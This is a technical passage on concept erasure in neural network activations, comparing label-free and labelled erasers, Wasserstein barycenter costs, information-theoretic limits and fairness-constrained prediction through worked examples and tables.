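This eraser merges each point $x$ below 1 with the point $x+1$. In general, a label-free eraser erases a concept completely by merging activations into groups that each have the same mix of classes as the whole population. Sending each group to its mean minimises the mean squared edit, which then equals the average variance within groups. When there are finitely many activations, Rassouli and Gündüz show that finding the best groups is a linear programme. They solve it for an activation with the values 1 to 4 and a two-valued private variable. The largest resulting group is about two thirds ones and one third twos,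 and moves to 1.325.

They also prove that if a single-number activation and a continuous concept are jointly Gaussian and correlated, no label-free eraser can achieve complete erasure and keep anything, however weak the correlation is. There are infinitely many possible activations here, but also infinitely many possible labels. With the label, the eraser only has to subtract the part of the activation that the concept predicts. (An activation with many entries fares better, because the eraser can keep whatever is independent of the one score that best predicts the concept.)

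| Example | Least cost with the label | Least cost without it | Cost of sending everything to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two intervals | 0.083 | 0.188 | 0.271 |
| Four values | 0.092 | 0.241 | 1.109 |
| Gaussian pair, variance 1, correlation 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

### What the missing label costs

A note by the research group EleutherAI helps to explain these gaps. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* considers all functions of the activation, linear or not, and finds the one that defeats linear probes at the lowest edit cost. Write $f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X=x]$ for the expected label given the activation. For a two-valued concept, the solution is

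$$r(x)=x-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}\,\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr).$$

The proof uses the fact that the eraser's output depends only on $X$, so its covariance with $Z$ equals its covariance with $f(X)$. The eraser can therefore treat $f(X)$ as the label and subtract what a linear regression on $f(X)$ predicts.

A companion note, EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, solves the same problem for an eraser that knows the label. If $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, the two costs are

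$$p_0p_1\|\delta\|^2\ \text{ with the label},\qquad \frac{p_0p_1\|\delta\|^2}{\lambda}\ \text{ without it}.$$

So the cost of equalising the means rises by a factor of $1/\lambda$ when the label is unknown. If the activation reveals the label, $\lambda$ is 1 and the cost stays the same. If an ideal probe gives class 1 a probability of 40% for half the inputs and 60% for the rest, $\lambda$ is 0.04 and the cost is 25 times as high. Removing a weakly encoded concept takes a small edit if the label is known, but without the label the eraser must make nearly the same edit to both classes.

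Complete erasure also makes the class means equal, so the second expression is a lower bound on the cost of complete label-free erasure. The bound is exact for the two points and the two intervals, where the formula for $r$ gives the same erasers as before. It is uninformative for the disk and the ring because their means already coincide, so $r$ leaves every activation where it is. Even for linear erasure, EleutherAI regards estimating $f$ as the main difficulty, especially in high dimensions, and suggests training a neural network to do it. Its demonstration uses a toy problem in which $f$ is known exactly.

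### Why a labelled eraser can add information

Label-free erasers have one advantage. Their output depends on the label only through the activation, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(X';Z)\le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Anyone who holds the original activation can apply the eraser and then run any probe on the result. No probe can therefore do better on the edited activations than the best probe does on the originals. However badly someone fits a label-free eraser, it cannot make the concept easier to read for an ideal probe.

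A labelled eraser has no such guarantee, because its edit depends on the label. In the two-point example, the labelled eraser from *Oracle LEACE* adds 1/4 to every activation in class 0 and subtracts 1/4 from every activation in class 1. Both class means become 1/2, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But class 0 now has the values 1/4 and 5/4, and class 1 has −1/4 and 3/4, so a nonlinear probe can identify the class every time. The best probe on the original activations was right 75% of the time.

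EleutherAI warns of this danger. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on such data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose observed similar "backfiring" with their quadratic eraser. EleutherAI considers the labelled eraser best suited to a frozen model, which cannot learn from the artefacts.

A tiny error in a barycenter eraser can leak a lot of information about the class. Suppose the eraser for the two points sends class 0's share of the middle mass to 0.5 and class 1's share to 0.501. A probe can then identify the class of the half of the inputs that lie in the middle and is at chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as before the edit.

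### Predicted labels

If the true label is missing, the eraser can use a probe to predict an activation's class and then apply that class's map. This procedure depends only on the activation, so it cannot add information about the concept, but some of the existing information usually remains.

In the two-point example, the probe labels every 0 as class 0 and every 1 as class 1. If the eraser uses these predicted labels to choose between the maps fitted on the true labels, it moves two thirds of all activations to 1/2 and leaves the rest in place. The best probe's accuracy falls from 75% to about 58%, at a transport cost of 0.167. The maps would erase the concept completely if the labels were correct, but the probe mislabels a quarter of the inputs, which therefore receive the wrong map.

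One can instead fit new maps that give the predicted classes the same distribution. For the two points and the two intervals, this erases the concept completely and again gives the best label-free eraser. The erasure is complete because, among activations with the same predicted label, the true classes have the same distribution.

Usually they do not, because a probe makes most of its errors where the classes overlap. Suppose the classes are $N(-1,1)$ and $N(1,1)$, equally common, and the probe predicts class 0 for negative values. It is right 84% of the time. Its errors tend to lie close to zero, so class 1 activations mistaken for class 0 are near the top of the negative group, and class 0 activations mistaken for class 1 are near the bottom of the positive group. Optimal transport on a line preserves order within each group, so low values are still more likely to come from class 0 after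 the edit. The edited activation is independent of the predicted label, but the best probe for the true label still reaches about 62% accuracy.

A better approach is to use the labels to train a single map that doesn't need them at run time. Gazdieva and colleagues do this for image restoration, where the classes are types of image damage and the target is the distribution of clean images. They train one shared network to edit the images and one auxiliary network per class to penalise any mismatch between that class's output and the target. The label determines which auxiliary network is used in training, and only the shared network is needed at run time. Because the method penalises mismatches without forbidding them, it does not guarantee complete erasure. It also takes the target as given, whereas an eraser has to find the target with the lowest transport cost.

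### Fair prediction without the protected attribute

Fairness researchers work under the same restriction when a protected attribute such as gender is unavailable or the law forbids a predictor to use it. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, and "unawareness" means the predictor cannot take the attribute as an input. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) find the most accurate predictor that meets both requirements when there are two groups.

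Let $\eta(x)$ be the expected outcome for a person with features $x$, which is the best prediction under squared error when parity is not required. Requiring parity makes this a label-free erasure problem with a single number as output, where the task is to change $\eta$ as little as possible, in mean squared distance, so that the result is independent of the group.

The first step is to subtract one group's distribution of features from the other's. Any part the groups share cancels out, and it doesn't affect parity because a single rule treats it identically in both. This leaves an excess of group 1 in some regions and an equal excess of group 2 in others. A predictor satisfies parity exactly when it gives these two excesses the same distribution of predictions. Since the excesses do not overlap, each can have its own map, and the problem is again to find a barycenter.

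The cost of moving a prediction to $y$ is now

$$\frac{(\eta(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|},\qquad \Delta(x)\ \propto\ \frac{\Pr(Z=1\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{\Pr(Z=2\mid x)}{p_2}.$$

The formula divides by $|\Delta|$ because the group is unknown. Where the groups are nearly balanced, the excess is a small share of the people present, but the predictor cannot single them out, so it has to shift the prediction for everyone. Where the groups are exactly balanced, it leaves the prediction at $\eta(x)$. If the features include the group itself, the formula reduces to the labelled one.

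Divol and Gaucher prove that, under a mild regularity condition, there is exactly one optimal predictor, and that outside the balanced regions it depends on a person's features only through $\eta(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$. Since $\Delta(x)$ measures how strongly the features indicate one group or the other, the predictor in effect estimates the attribute it is not given. Two people with the same expected outcome can therefore receive different predictions because one has features more typical of group 1.

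They also prove that such predictors disturb the ranking within groups. If the features never determine which group a person belongs to, and $\eta$ does not already satisfy parity, then no predictor that satisfies parity can preserve the strict order of $\eta$ within both groups. Some people in the same group who differed in expected outcome end up tied or reversed. In the example with two intervals, this happens even though some features reveal the group. The label-free eraser moves 0.9 to 1.15 and 1.1 to 0.35, which reverses the order of two members of class 1. The labelled eraser multiplies every value in class 1 by 3/4, which preserves their order.

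## Whether the smallest edit keeps the most information

The size of an edit doesn't determine how much information it destroys. Multiplying every activation by −1 moves most of them a long way but loses no information, because it can be reversed. Rounding numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 to the nearest thousandth makes a mean squared change of less than one ten-millionth, but leaves only about 2,000 different values. The barycenter gives the smallest mean squared change of any complete erasure. Whether it also keeps the most information depends on whether the reader of the edited activation knows the concept label.

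Some methods try to preserve information directly. For label-free erasers and finitely many activations, Rassouli and Gündüz show that keeping the most information is a linear programme with the same constraints as the one for making the smallest edit, but a different objective. Simai and colleagues base their erasure method on reconstructing the original activation.

Information here means mutual information, measured in bits. The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the original activation $X$ (a fair coin has 1 bit), and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ once the label $Z$ is known. The mutual information $I(X';X)$ is how much knowing the edited activation $X'$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$.

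### An upper bound on what survives

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that an eraser that sees only the activation and erases the concept completely satisfies

$$I(X';X)\ \le\ H(X\mid Z).$$

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

$$I(X';X)=I(X';Z)+I(X';X\mid Z)-I(X';Z\mid X).$$

Complete erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is the information the edited activation adds about the label once the original is known, which is zero for a label-free eraser. This leaves $I(X';X\mid Z)$, which cannot exceed $H(X\mid Z)$. The two are equal exactly when the edited activation and the label together determine the original. For a labelled eraser, the last term can be positive, but it is subtracted, so the bound still holds.

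The bound allows erasure to keep much of the information in an embedding. Suppose there are 8,192 equally likely word embeddings, split evenly between two classes, with no embedding in both. Each embedding then carries 13 bits, and the bound allows erasure to keep 12 of them. In general, if the activation determines the label, then under this bound erasure has to remove only the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a two-valued concept.

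By the same identity, a label-free eraser that keeps $u$ bits must leak at least $u-H(X\mid Z)$ bits about the concept, or at least one bit for each bit kept above the limit. An eraser can keep $u$ bits by passing the activation through unchanged with some probability and outputting a blank otherwise, which leaks $u\,I(X;Z)/H(X)$ bits. The minimum leakage therefore lies between these two bounds, which the paper takes from *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*. In the word example, an eraser that keeps 12.5 of the 13 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits, and need not leak more than 0.96.

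When classes overlap, the bound may be impossible to reach. In the earlier example with two possible activations and two classes, $H(X\mid Z)$ is 0.81 bits, but a label-free eraser cannot keep any information. The labelled barycenter eraser keeps 0.5 bits, because half of its outputs identify the original activation and the other half carry no information about it. The last term of the identity accounts for the remaining 0.31 bits.

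### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits* also constructs erasers, which it calls perfect erasure functions, that are meant to reach the bound. The paper again assumes that the classes do not overlap, and it also assumes that activations take finitely many values. For example, if there are four equally likely activations, two in each class, the eraser sends one activation from each class to output $a$ and the other two to output $b$. The output is independent of the class, but together with the label it identifies the activation, so the eraser keeps 1 bit, the most that the bound allows. The same pairing works whenever the classes have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order.

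If the lists differ, the eraser fixes a common target distribution $Q$ and couples each class with it. A coupling $\Gamma$ of $P_z$ and $Q$ keeps $H(P_z)+H(Q)-H(\Gamma)$ bits, so for a given target the best coupling is the one with the lowest entropy, roughly the one that splits mass least. Finding this coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. The paper tries each class's own distribution as the target, as well as a candidate from Bayesian optimisation, which searches using a small number of well-chosen trials.

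The paper states that the bound is unattainable in this case. That is true only of deterministic erasers, and the paper's own eraser for unequal classes is randomised. Suppose two equally common classes have two activations each, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 in one class and 1/2 and 1/2 in the other. The bound is 0.96 bits. Using either class's distribution as the target keeps at most 0.73 bits. But a target with three points, of mass 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, reaches the bound:

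- In the first class, the likelier activation goes to the first point three quarters of the time and to the second point otherwise. The other activation goes to the third point.
- In the second class, one activation always goes to the first point. The other goes to the second point a third of the time and to the third point otherwise.

Both classes end up with the same distribution, and one can still recover the original from the output and the label together. For any finite classes, one can build such a shared distribution by lining up their cumulative probabilities and cutting wherever any class has a step.

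Reaching the bound does not depend on how far the eraser moves activations. When the activations within each class are equally likely, any random one-to-one assignment reaches it, according to the paper. An eraser could therefore make a large edit, sending neighbouring activations to opposite ends of the space, and still reach the bound.

The experiments begin with synthetic data, where the bound is known. Each of two groups has its own finite set of points in three dimensions, and the researchers draw 10,000 samples from each. To measure utility, they train a classifier to identify which original point produced each edited one. The linear methods INLP and LEACE keep much of the information but leave the concept detectable. Two trained nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, remove the concept but compress the points into a small region and lose most of the other information. The perfect erasure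 functions remove the concept and reach the bound when the groups have matching distributions. When the distributions differ, they fall short of the bound, and Bayesian optimisation helps slightly.

The other tests use real embeddings. One removes gender from GloVe word vectors, and another removes religion, which has six groups, from 3,072-dimensional embeddings of online comments. The paper calls these GPT-4 embeddings, although they come from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. Here the researchers measure utility by how accurately a neural network reconstructs the original embeddings. In both tests, the perfect erasure functions leak less than the other methods but have about the same utility as FaRM and KRaM. When a model predicts toxicity from the edited comment embeddings, its predictions depend less on religion and its squared error rises slightly.

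That utility result is weak for a method designed to keep as much information as possible. The paper suggests that the cause is having to estimate the distributions from a limited sample in a high-dimensional space. The arbitrary pairing may also contribute, because it ignores distance and can give neighbouring outputs to very different originals. A regression network learns smooth functions most easily, so the information is then present in principle but hard to extract. The method is also limited in practice because its algorithm edits a complete set of labelled embeddings and provides no mapping for new ones.

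### A theorem that supplies the label

Xu and Strohmer argue that the barycenter is the best choice for utility as well as for edit cost. The first version of their paper claimed that the barycenter eraser's output, $\bar X$, contains all the information in the output of any other complete eraser, which would make it the best output for predicting any target variable $Y$. The proof correctly showed that $\bar X$ and the label together determine the other eraser's output, but it then dropped the label, and $\bar X$ alone need not determine that output. The first version also claimed that the barycenter maximises the entropy of the output. This cannot be true for continuous activations, because doubling every edited activation adds one bit of entropy per entry.

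The revised version drops the entropy claim and scores the edited activation together with the label. It assumes that every class has a density and considers deterministic erasers whose output $X'$ is independent of $Z$. The theorem says that for every target $Y$,

$$I(Y;X',Z)\ \le\ I(Y;\bar X,Z),$$

and it gives matching results for related measures, such as the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ and the squared error of the best prediction.

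This version is correct. Within each class, the optimal map to the barycenter is invertible, so $\bar X$ and $Z$ together determine $X$. Every eraser computes its output from $X$ and $Z$, so no output can contain information that is missing from $\bar X$ and $Z$.

The proof uses only one property of the barycenter, that the maps onto it are invertible within each class. Any other complete eraser with this property gets the same score for every $Y$. In the worked example with two Gaussians, moving one class onto the other has twice the edit cost of the barycenter and the same utility by this measure. Saillenfest's standard Gaussian target also gets the same score. This follows from the theorem, since an eraser is optimal for all targets exactly when its output and the label together carry the same information as $\bar X$ and the label. Only edit cost distinguishes the barycenter from the other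 erasers with the same score, so Xu and Strohmer claim more than they prove when they introduce their experiment on face images by saying that the theorem characterises the barycenter as the optimal neutral distribution.

For two classes, the barycenter eraser ties for keeping the most information, even when the class distributions have no densities. It moves both members of each optimally coupled pair $(x_0,x_1)$ to their weighted mean $m$. If a different pair $(x_0',x_1')$ had the same mean, $x_0-x_0'$ and $x_1-x_1'$ would point in opposite directions, and exchanging partners would lower the transport cost, which is impossible in an optimal coupling. So $m$ identifies the pair, and $m$ with the label identifies the original activation. The smallest complete edit therefore loses no information once the label is known, even when the eraser has to split mass at random.

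Xu and Strohmer supply the label because the relation between $Y$ and the activation can differ between classes, so a score without the label can underestimate what each class retains. This makes sense for a researcher who studies each class separately. But a classifier trained on erased biographies usually doesn't have the label, and if it did, there would be little point in erasing it. For a reader without the label, complete erasure gives

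$$I(Y;X')=I(Y;X'\mid Z)-I(X';Z\mid Y).$$

The subtracted term is the information the edited activation gives about the label when $Y$ is already known. It can be as large as the term before it, in which case the edited activation carries no information about $Y$.

### Flipping one class

Suppose two classes are equally common, and $u$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each. The activation is $u$ in class 0 and $u+4$ in class 1. The sign of $u$ gives a second concept, such as whether a review is positive.

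The barycenter eraser adds 2 in class 0 and subtracts 2 in class 1, so $X'=u+2$ in both. The edit cost is 4, and a probe can read the sign of $u$ by checking whether $X'$ is above 2.

Suppose the map for class 0 stays the same, but the map for class 1 now sends $u+4$ to $2-u$. Both classes are still spread evenly between 1 and 3, so erasure is still complete, and the map is still invertible within each class. But an edited value of 2.5 is now equally likely to come from $u=0.5$ in class 0 or $u=-0.5$ in class 1, so no probe can predict the sign of $u$ better than chance.

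| Eraser | Edit cost | Information about the sign, label known | Information about the sign, label unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barycenter | 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Class 1 flipped | 4.67 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The bound from *Fundamental Limits* does not distinguish between the two erasers either. To keep the entropies finite, suppose $u$ is either −1 or 1. Both erasers then keep 1 bit about the original activation, the maximum. After the flip, however, that bit combines the two concepts, because it is the sign of $u$ for class 0 and the opposite sign for class 1.

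That combination can be a target too. If $Y$ is positive when $u$ is positive in class 0 or negative in class 1, the flipped eraser keeps $Y$ perfectly readable and the barycenter eraser hides it completely. This is a counterexample to Xu and Strohmer's first version. No other eraser could be best for every target either, because a reader who could recover both the sign of $u$ and this $Y$ from $X'$ could deduce the class by comparing them, which complete erasure rules out.

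In this example the smallest edit preserves the more natural concept because the sign of $u$ points the same way in both classes. If the activation in class 1 were instead $4-u$, the minimal-cost complete eraser would again subtract 2 in class 1, giving $2-u$ there and $u+2$ in class 0, and the sign of $u$ would be lost. To keep the sign fully readable, an eraser must send the positive activations of both classes to one common target and the negative ones to another. The positive halves are 3 apart and the negative halves 5 apart, so by the two-class formula this costs at least $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{9+25}{2}=4.25$. Reversing the order of class 1 keeps the sign readable at a cost of 4.67. Because optimal transport matches activations by position, it keeps a second concept readable without the label only to the extent that the matched activations agree on that concept, and the edit cost does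 not measure this agreement.

### What a correlated concept must lose

The sign of $u$ was independent of the erased concept, so it could survive intact. A concept $Y$ that is correlated with $Z$ cannot. By the identity for readers without the label,

$$I(Y;X')\ \le\ I(Y;X'\mid Z)\ \le\ H(Y\mid Z).$$

Consider a set of biographies of nurses and doctors, half of them women, in which 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are doctors. Profession carries 1 bit of information. Once gender is known, the remaining uncertainty about profession is

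$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\ \text{bits}.$$

An eraser that completely removes gender can keep at most 0.47 of the 1 bit of information about profession. The other 0.53 bits are the information that profession carries about gender.

A reader who doesn't know the label gets even less information. In *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022) study how much information about useful data one can release while limiting what it reveals about a private variable. For perfect privacy, they derive an upper bound that is exact when the useful data have two values and the release mechanism also has access to the private variable. In the example with nurses and doctors, the maximum is 0.2 bits.

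Any probe that predicts profession from $X'$ must predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. If that rate is $r$, the probe is wrong about at least $|0.9-r|$ of the women and $|r-0.1|$ of the men. These two shares add up to at least 0.8, so the average error is at least 40%, and no probe can predict profession with more than 60% accuracy.

An eraser can reach both limits. It outputs "doctor" for the 10% of women who are doctors and for 10% of the men, chosen at random from the male doctors. It outputs "nurse" for the 10% of men who are nurses and for 10% of the women, chosen at random from the female nurses. Everyone else gets the same blank. A reader who sees only the output knows the profession of 20% of the people and has to guess the rest. A reader who also knows each person's gender loses no information about profession, because a blank means "nurse" for a woman and "doctor"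 for a man.

| Share of women who are nurses and of men who are doctors | Upper bound $H(Y\mid Z)$ | Most information without the label | Best accuracy without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.2 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits | 51% |

The 75% row has the same probabilities as the example with two possible activations, if $Y$ is the activation itself. The barycenter eraser kept 0.5 bits in that example, so the smallest complete edit there also keeps the most information that any reader without the label can get.

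These limits assume that the eraser has access to the label or can compute it from the activation. If its only input is $Y$, no information can survive, as *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves for any two correlated binary variables.

The table also affects how to read utility scores. If complete erasure of gender in the 90% case lowers accuracy on profession from 100% to 60%, none of that loss was avoidable. If accuracy stays well above 60% on the same population, some information about gender must remain, even if no probe has detected it.

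## Wasserstein cost as an edit budget

Let $V = \sum_z p_z W_2(P_z,\nu^*)^2$ be the edit cost of the barycenter eraser, which is the minimum for any complete eraser. $V$ is hard to interpret on its own because it is in squared activation units. Doubling every activation quadruples $V$ but leaves the concept exactly as readable. The square root of $V$ is easier to picture, since it is the root-mean-square distance that the eraser moves an activation, but it also depends on the scale of the layer.

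### Measuring the cost against the variance

Dividing by the total variance $\operatorname{Var}(X)$, the mean squared distance of the activations from their overall mean, removes the units. The total variance is also the edit cost of sending every activation to the overall mean, which destroys all information. Yang and Tabak (2019), in *Conditional Density Estimation, Latent Variable Discovery and Optimal Transport*, prove that

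$$\operatorname{Var}(X)-\operatorname{Var}(\nu^*)=V ,$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(\nu^*)$ is the variance of the edited activations. The share $V/\operatorname{Var}(X)$ therefore lies between 0 and 1.

For finitely many classes, the identity $\operatorname{Var}(X)=\operatorname{Var}(\nu^*)+V$ follows from the earlier grouping of points, one from each class, around their weighted mean $\bar x$. In each group, the points' weighted mean squared distance from any fixed point equals the squared distance of $\bar x$ from that fixed point plus the group's spread around $\bar x$. Taking the overall mean as the fixed point and averaging over the groups gives the identity. Yang and Tabak add that variance is the only measure of variability that is zero for a single point and satisfies the identity for every labelled distribution.

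The share is 0 when the classes already coincide and 1 only when each class is a single point. In the two-Gaussian example, the total variance is 6 and the barycenter's is 4, so complete erasure removes a third of the variance. For the disk and the ring, the share is about 20%.

Total variance is also half the mean squared distance between two randomly drawn activations, so it can be estimated for a real layer from measured distances. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) reports a mean distance of 81.59 between two activations at layer 6 of the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. If these distances vary little, the total variance is about 3,300. An eraser with a share of 1% would then move activations by about 6 units, or 7% of the mean distance between two activations.

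A concept can be strongly encoded even when the Wasserstein cost of erasing it is a small share of the variance. Yang and Tabak (2019), in *Clustering, factor discovery and optimal transport*, note that if every class is a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, the barycenter's standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations. For example, suppose two such classes in 1,000 dimensions are equally common and have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 1 and 1.2. The total variance is 1,220 and the barycenter's is 1,210, so the Wasserstein cost of complete erasure is less than 1% of the total variance. Yet a probe that measures an activation's distance from the mean identifies the class more than 99.9% of the time.

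### Comparing an eraser with the minimum

If an eraser's actual edit cost $C$ is less than $V$, erasure is incomplete, and no probe is needed to show this. If $C$ is greater than $V$, erasure may still be incomplete, because a large edit need not remove anything. When erasure is complete, any excess over $V$ is due to something else, such as a poorly chosen target or a missing label.

### The price depends on the metric

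Suppose class 0 consists of the points $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, class 1 consists of $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, and all four are equally common. The class depends on whether the two signs agree, so neither coordinate alone reveals it. The smallest edit that completely erases the class pairs points with the same first coordinate and sets their second coordinate to zero. It moves each point a distance of 1 and leaves the first coordinate unchanged.

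If we record the second coordinate in units a third the size, its values become 3 and −3. Pairing by the first coordinate would then cost 9, but pairing by the second costs only 4, so the barycenter eraser keeps the second coordinate and erases the first. Changing only the units therefore changes which half of the information the eraser destroys.

More generally, one can replace squared distance with $(x-y)^\top Q\,(x-y)$, where the positive-definite matrix $Q$ determines how heavily changes in each direction count. As Yang and Tabak point out, this is equivalent to multiplying the activations by $\sqrt Q$ and using ordinary squared distance, and the identity above still holds with the variance weighted in the same way. Setting $Q$ to the identity matrix gives the plain metric. Setting it to the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix gives the whitened metric, in which every direction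 has a variance of 1. Deriving $Q$ from how small edits affect the network's output gives an output-sensitive metric.

| Metric | Coordinate that survives | $V$ | Total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | First | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Whitened | Either, at equal cost | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Output-sensitive, if the output responds three times as strongly to the second coordinate | Second | 4 | 13 | 31% |

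The whitened cost stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so it is suitable for comparing layers or models. But it gives directions with almost no variance the same weight as the main ones, and sampling noise can dominate the estimate in those directions. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) avoids dependence on units in a different way, by limiting each step of its manifold-constrained eraser to a fixed fraction of the activation's mean distance to its nearest neighbours.

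The choice of metric $Q$ does not matter when the eraser only has to equalise the class means. When the eraser can use the label, shifting every class so that its mean lands on the overall mean minimises the cost for every $Q$. The choice starts to matter when the eraser also has to match the shapes of the class distributions. Each metric also provides a separate test, because an eraser whose cost is below the minimum in any one metric cannot be complete.

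### What later layers respond to

If the edited activation goes back into the network, the size of the edit is a proxy for the disturbance it causes. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes edit size from disturbance. To first order, an edit $\delta$ changes a score by $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. A short edit along $g$ can therefore raise or lower the score more than a long edit perpendicular to $g$, which has no first-order effect.

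In experiments, the effect of larger edits also depends on their direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) perturbs activations and measures the change further downstream. Small perturbations have little effect, a pattern called an activation plateau, but the plateau is narrower in some directions than in others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes earlier work on GPT-2 in which the output was much more sensitive to moving an activation towards another real activation than to moving it in a random direction. A barycenter eraser for two classes moves each activation part of the way towards an activation from the other class, so tests with random noise of the same length would tend to understate its effect.

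The effect is also not proportional to squared distance. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), perturbations at layer 1 barely changed the output probabilities until they had replaced more than 40% of the activation. Part of this pattern comes from measuring the change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which produced a similar step even for perturbations just before the output.

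Plain distance is still useful. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) replaces activations with approximations and compares the relative error with the KL divergence of the output. The rank correlation often exceeds 0.7 in larger models, though it is weaker in intermediate layers. Errors from erasure may behave differently from these errors, which come from approximating a layer's update. The result supports using distance to rank edits of one kind, but not to predict how much damage a given edit does.

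For a small edit $\delta$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over possible outputs and $g$ is now the gradient of the output's log-probability. Averaging $F$ over activations gives a single matrix $Q$, which defines an output-sensitive metric. The approximation fails for edits that leave the plateau. If moving along some direction doesn't change the output, it adds no transport cost, so the minimal-cost eraser may not be unique. The metric also favours erasers that disturb the output least, which suits bias removal. It suits amnesic probing less well, because that technique is meant to measure the size of the disturbance.

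### Erasing part of the way

When the transport cost of complete erasure is too high, an eraser can stop early. Let $U=\min_\nu\sum_z p_z W_2(P'_z,\nu)^2$ be the spread left between the classes, where $P'_z$ is the distribution of class $z$ after the edit. Before any edit, $U=V$. Moving every activation a fraction $t$ of the way to its place in the barycenter has a transport cost of $t^2V$ and leaves a spread of $(1-t)^2V$.

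No eraser leaves less spread for the same cost. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove this with the triangle inequality. Take any eraser with edit cost $C$, and let $\nu'$ be the barycenter of the edited classes. For each class,

$$W_2(P_z,\nu')\ \le\ W_2(P_z,P'_z)+W_2(P'_z,\nu') .$$

The triangle inequality also holds for root mean squares over the classes. On the right, these are at most $\sqrt C$ and exactly $\sqrt U$. On the left, the root mean square is at least $\sqrt V$, because the original classes have no closer common target than their own barycenter. Hence

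$$\sqrt C+\sqrt U\ \ge\ \sqrt V .$$

Moving a fraction $t$ of the way gives $t\sqrt V+(1-t)\sqrt V=\sqrt V$. Equality is possible because the classes move at constant speed along a geodesic, a shortest path between distributions, as *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) notes. The proof uses only distances and the existence of barycenters, so it holds in any number of dimensions.

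Halving the spread takes about 8.6% of the full transport cost, and removing three quarters of it takes 25%. The inequality also shows how efficiently an eraser reduces the spread for a given cost. In the worked example with two Gaussians, matching the means uses 1 out of the full cost of $V=2$ and leaves a spread of 1. The best partial eraser with the same transport cost would leave a spread of only 0.17, although a linear probe could still detect what remained.

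Chzhen and Schreuder study prediction. They start with the best prediction of some outcome for each person and aim to bring the groups' distributions of predictions closer together with the smallest mean squared change. The best compromise is a weighted average of the original prediction and the fully fair one. It preserves the order of people within each group and the overall average prediction. If a training objective minimises $C+\lambda U$, penalising the spread instead of fixing a limit on it, the best fraction is $t=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty weight of 9 moves the classes 90% of the way to complete erasure, which no finite weight achieves.

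The weights $p_z$ are also a choice. Frequency weights move a minority most of the way towards the majority, equal weights move both groups halfway, and inverse weights move the majority towards the minority.

More data doesn't reduce the accuracy lost to fairness. In the worst case, any method that meets the limit on spread with high probability has an error of at least the larger of the usual estimation error and $t^2V$, and only the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. Estimation also makes the limit easy to exceed. In simulations with 10 features, five groups and 500 observations, plugging the desired fraction directly into a fitted linear model left more spread than allowed in almost half of the runs. A more cautious fraction consistently reduced the spread but made predictions less accurate.

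Chzhen and Schreuder compared three methods on the real-world Communities and Crime dataset over 100 random splits. A random forest followed by transport of its predictions gave the best trade-off at every level of unfairness. A linear method that shifts only the group means did reasonably well at moderate levels but could not reach very low ones. The transport step uses a ranking method that works only for one-dimensional predictions. The rank of a new value among earlier ones has the same distribution in every group, so the step makes predictions exactly independent of the group for any sample size. This guarantee averages over the possible samples used to fit the step, so predictions from any one fitted version can still depend on the group.

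### Small distances can leave large leakage

Suppose class 0 is a single point at 0, class 1 is a single point at 2, and the two are equally common. The barycenter is the point 1, and $V=1$. Moving both classes 90% of the way puts them at 0.9 and 1.1. This move has a transport cost of 0.81 and removes 99% of the spread, but a probe with a threshold at 1 still classifies every input correctly.

Alternatively, the eraser could move a random 90% of the inputs all the way to 1 and leave the rest alone. This costs 0.90. A probe is right half the time on the inputs at 1 and always right on the rest, so its accuracy is 55%.

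| Edit | Edit cost | Spread left | Best probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input, 90% of the way | 0.81 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A random 90% of inputs, all the way | 0.90 | 0.05 | 55% |
| Every input, all the way | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The partial move leaves one fifth as much spread as the random edit but ten times as much leakage. The best probe's accuracy depends on the total variation, which doesn't account for distance. Two distinct points have a total variation of 1 however close together they are.

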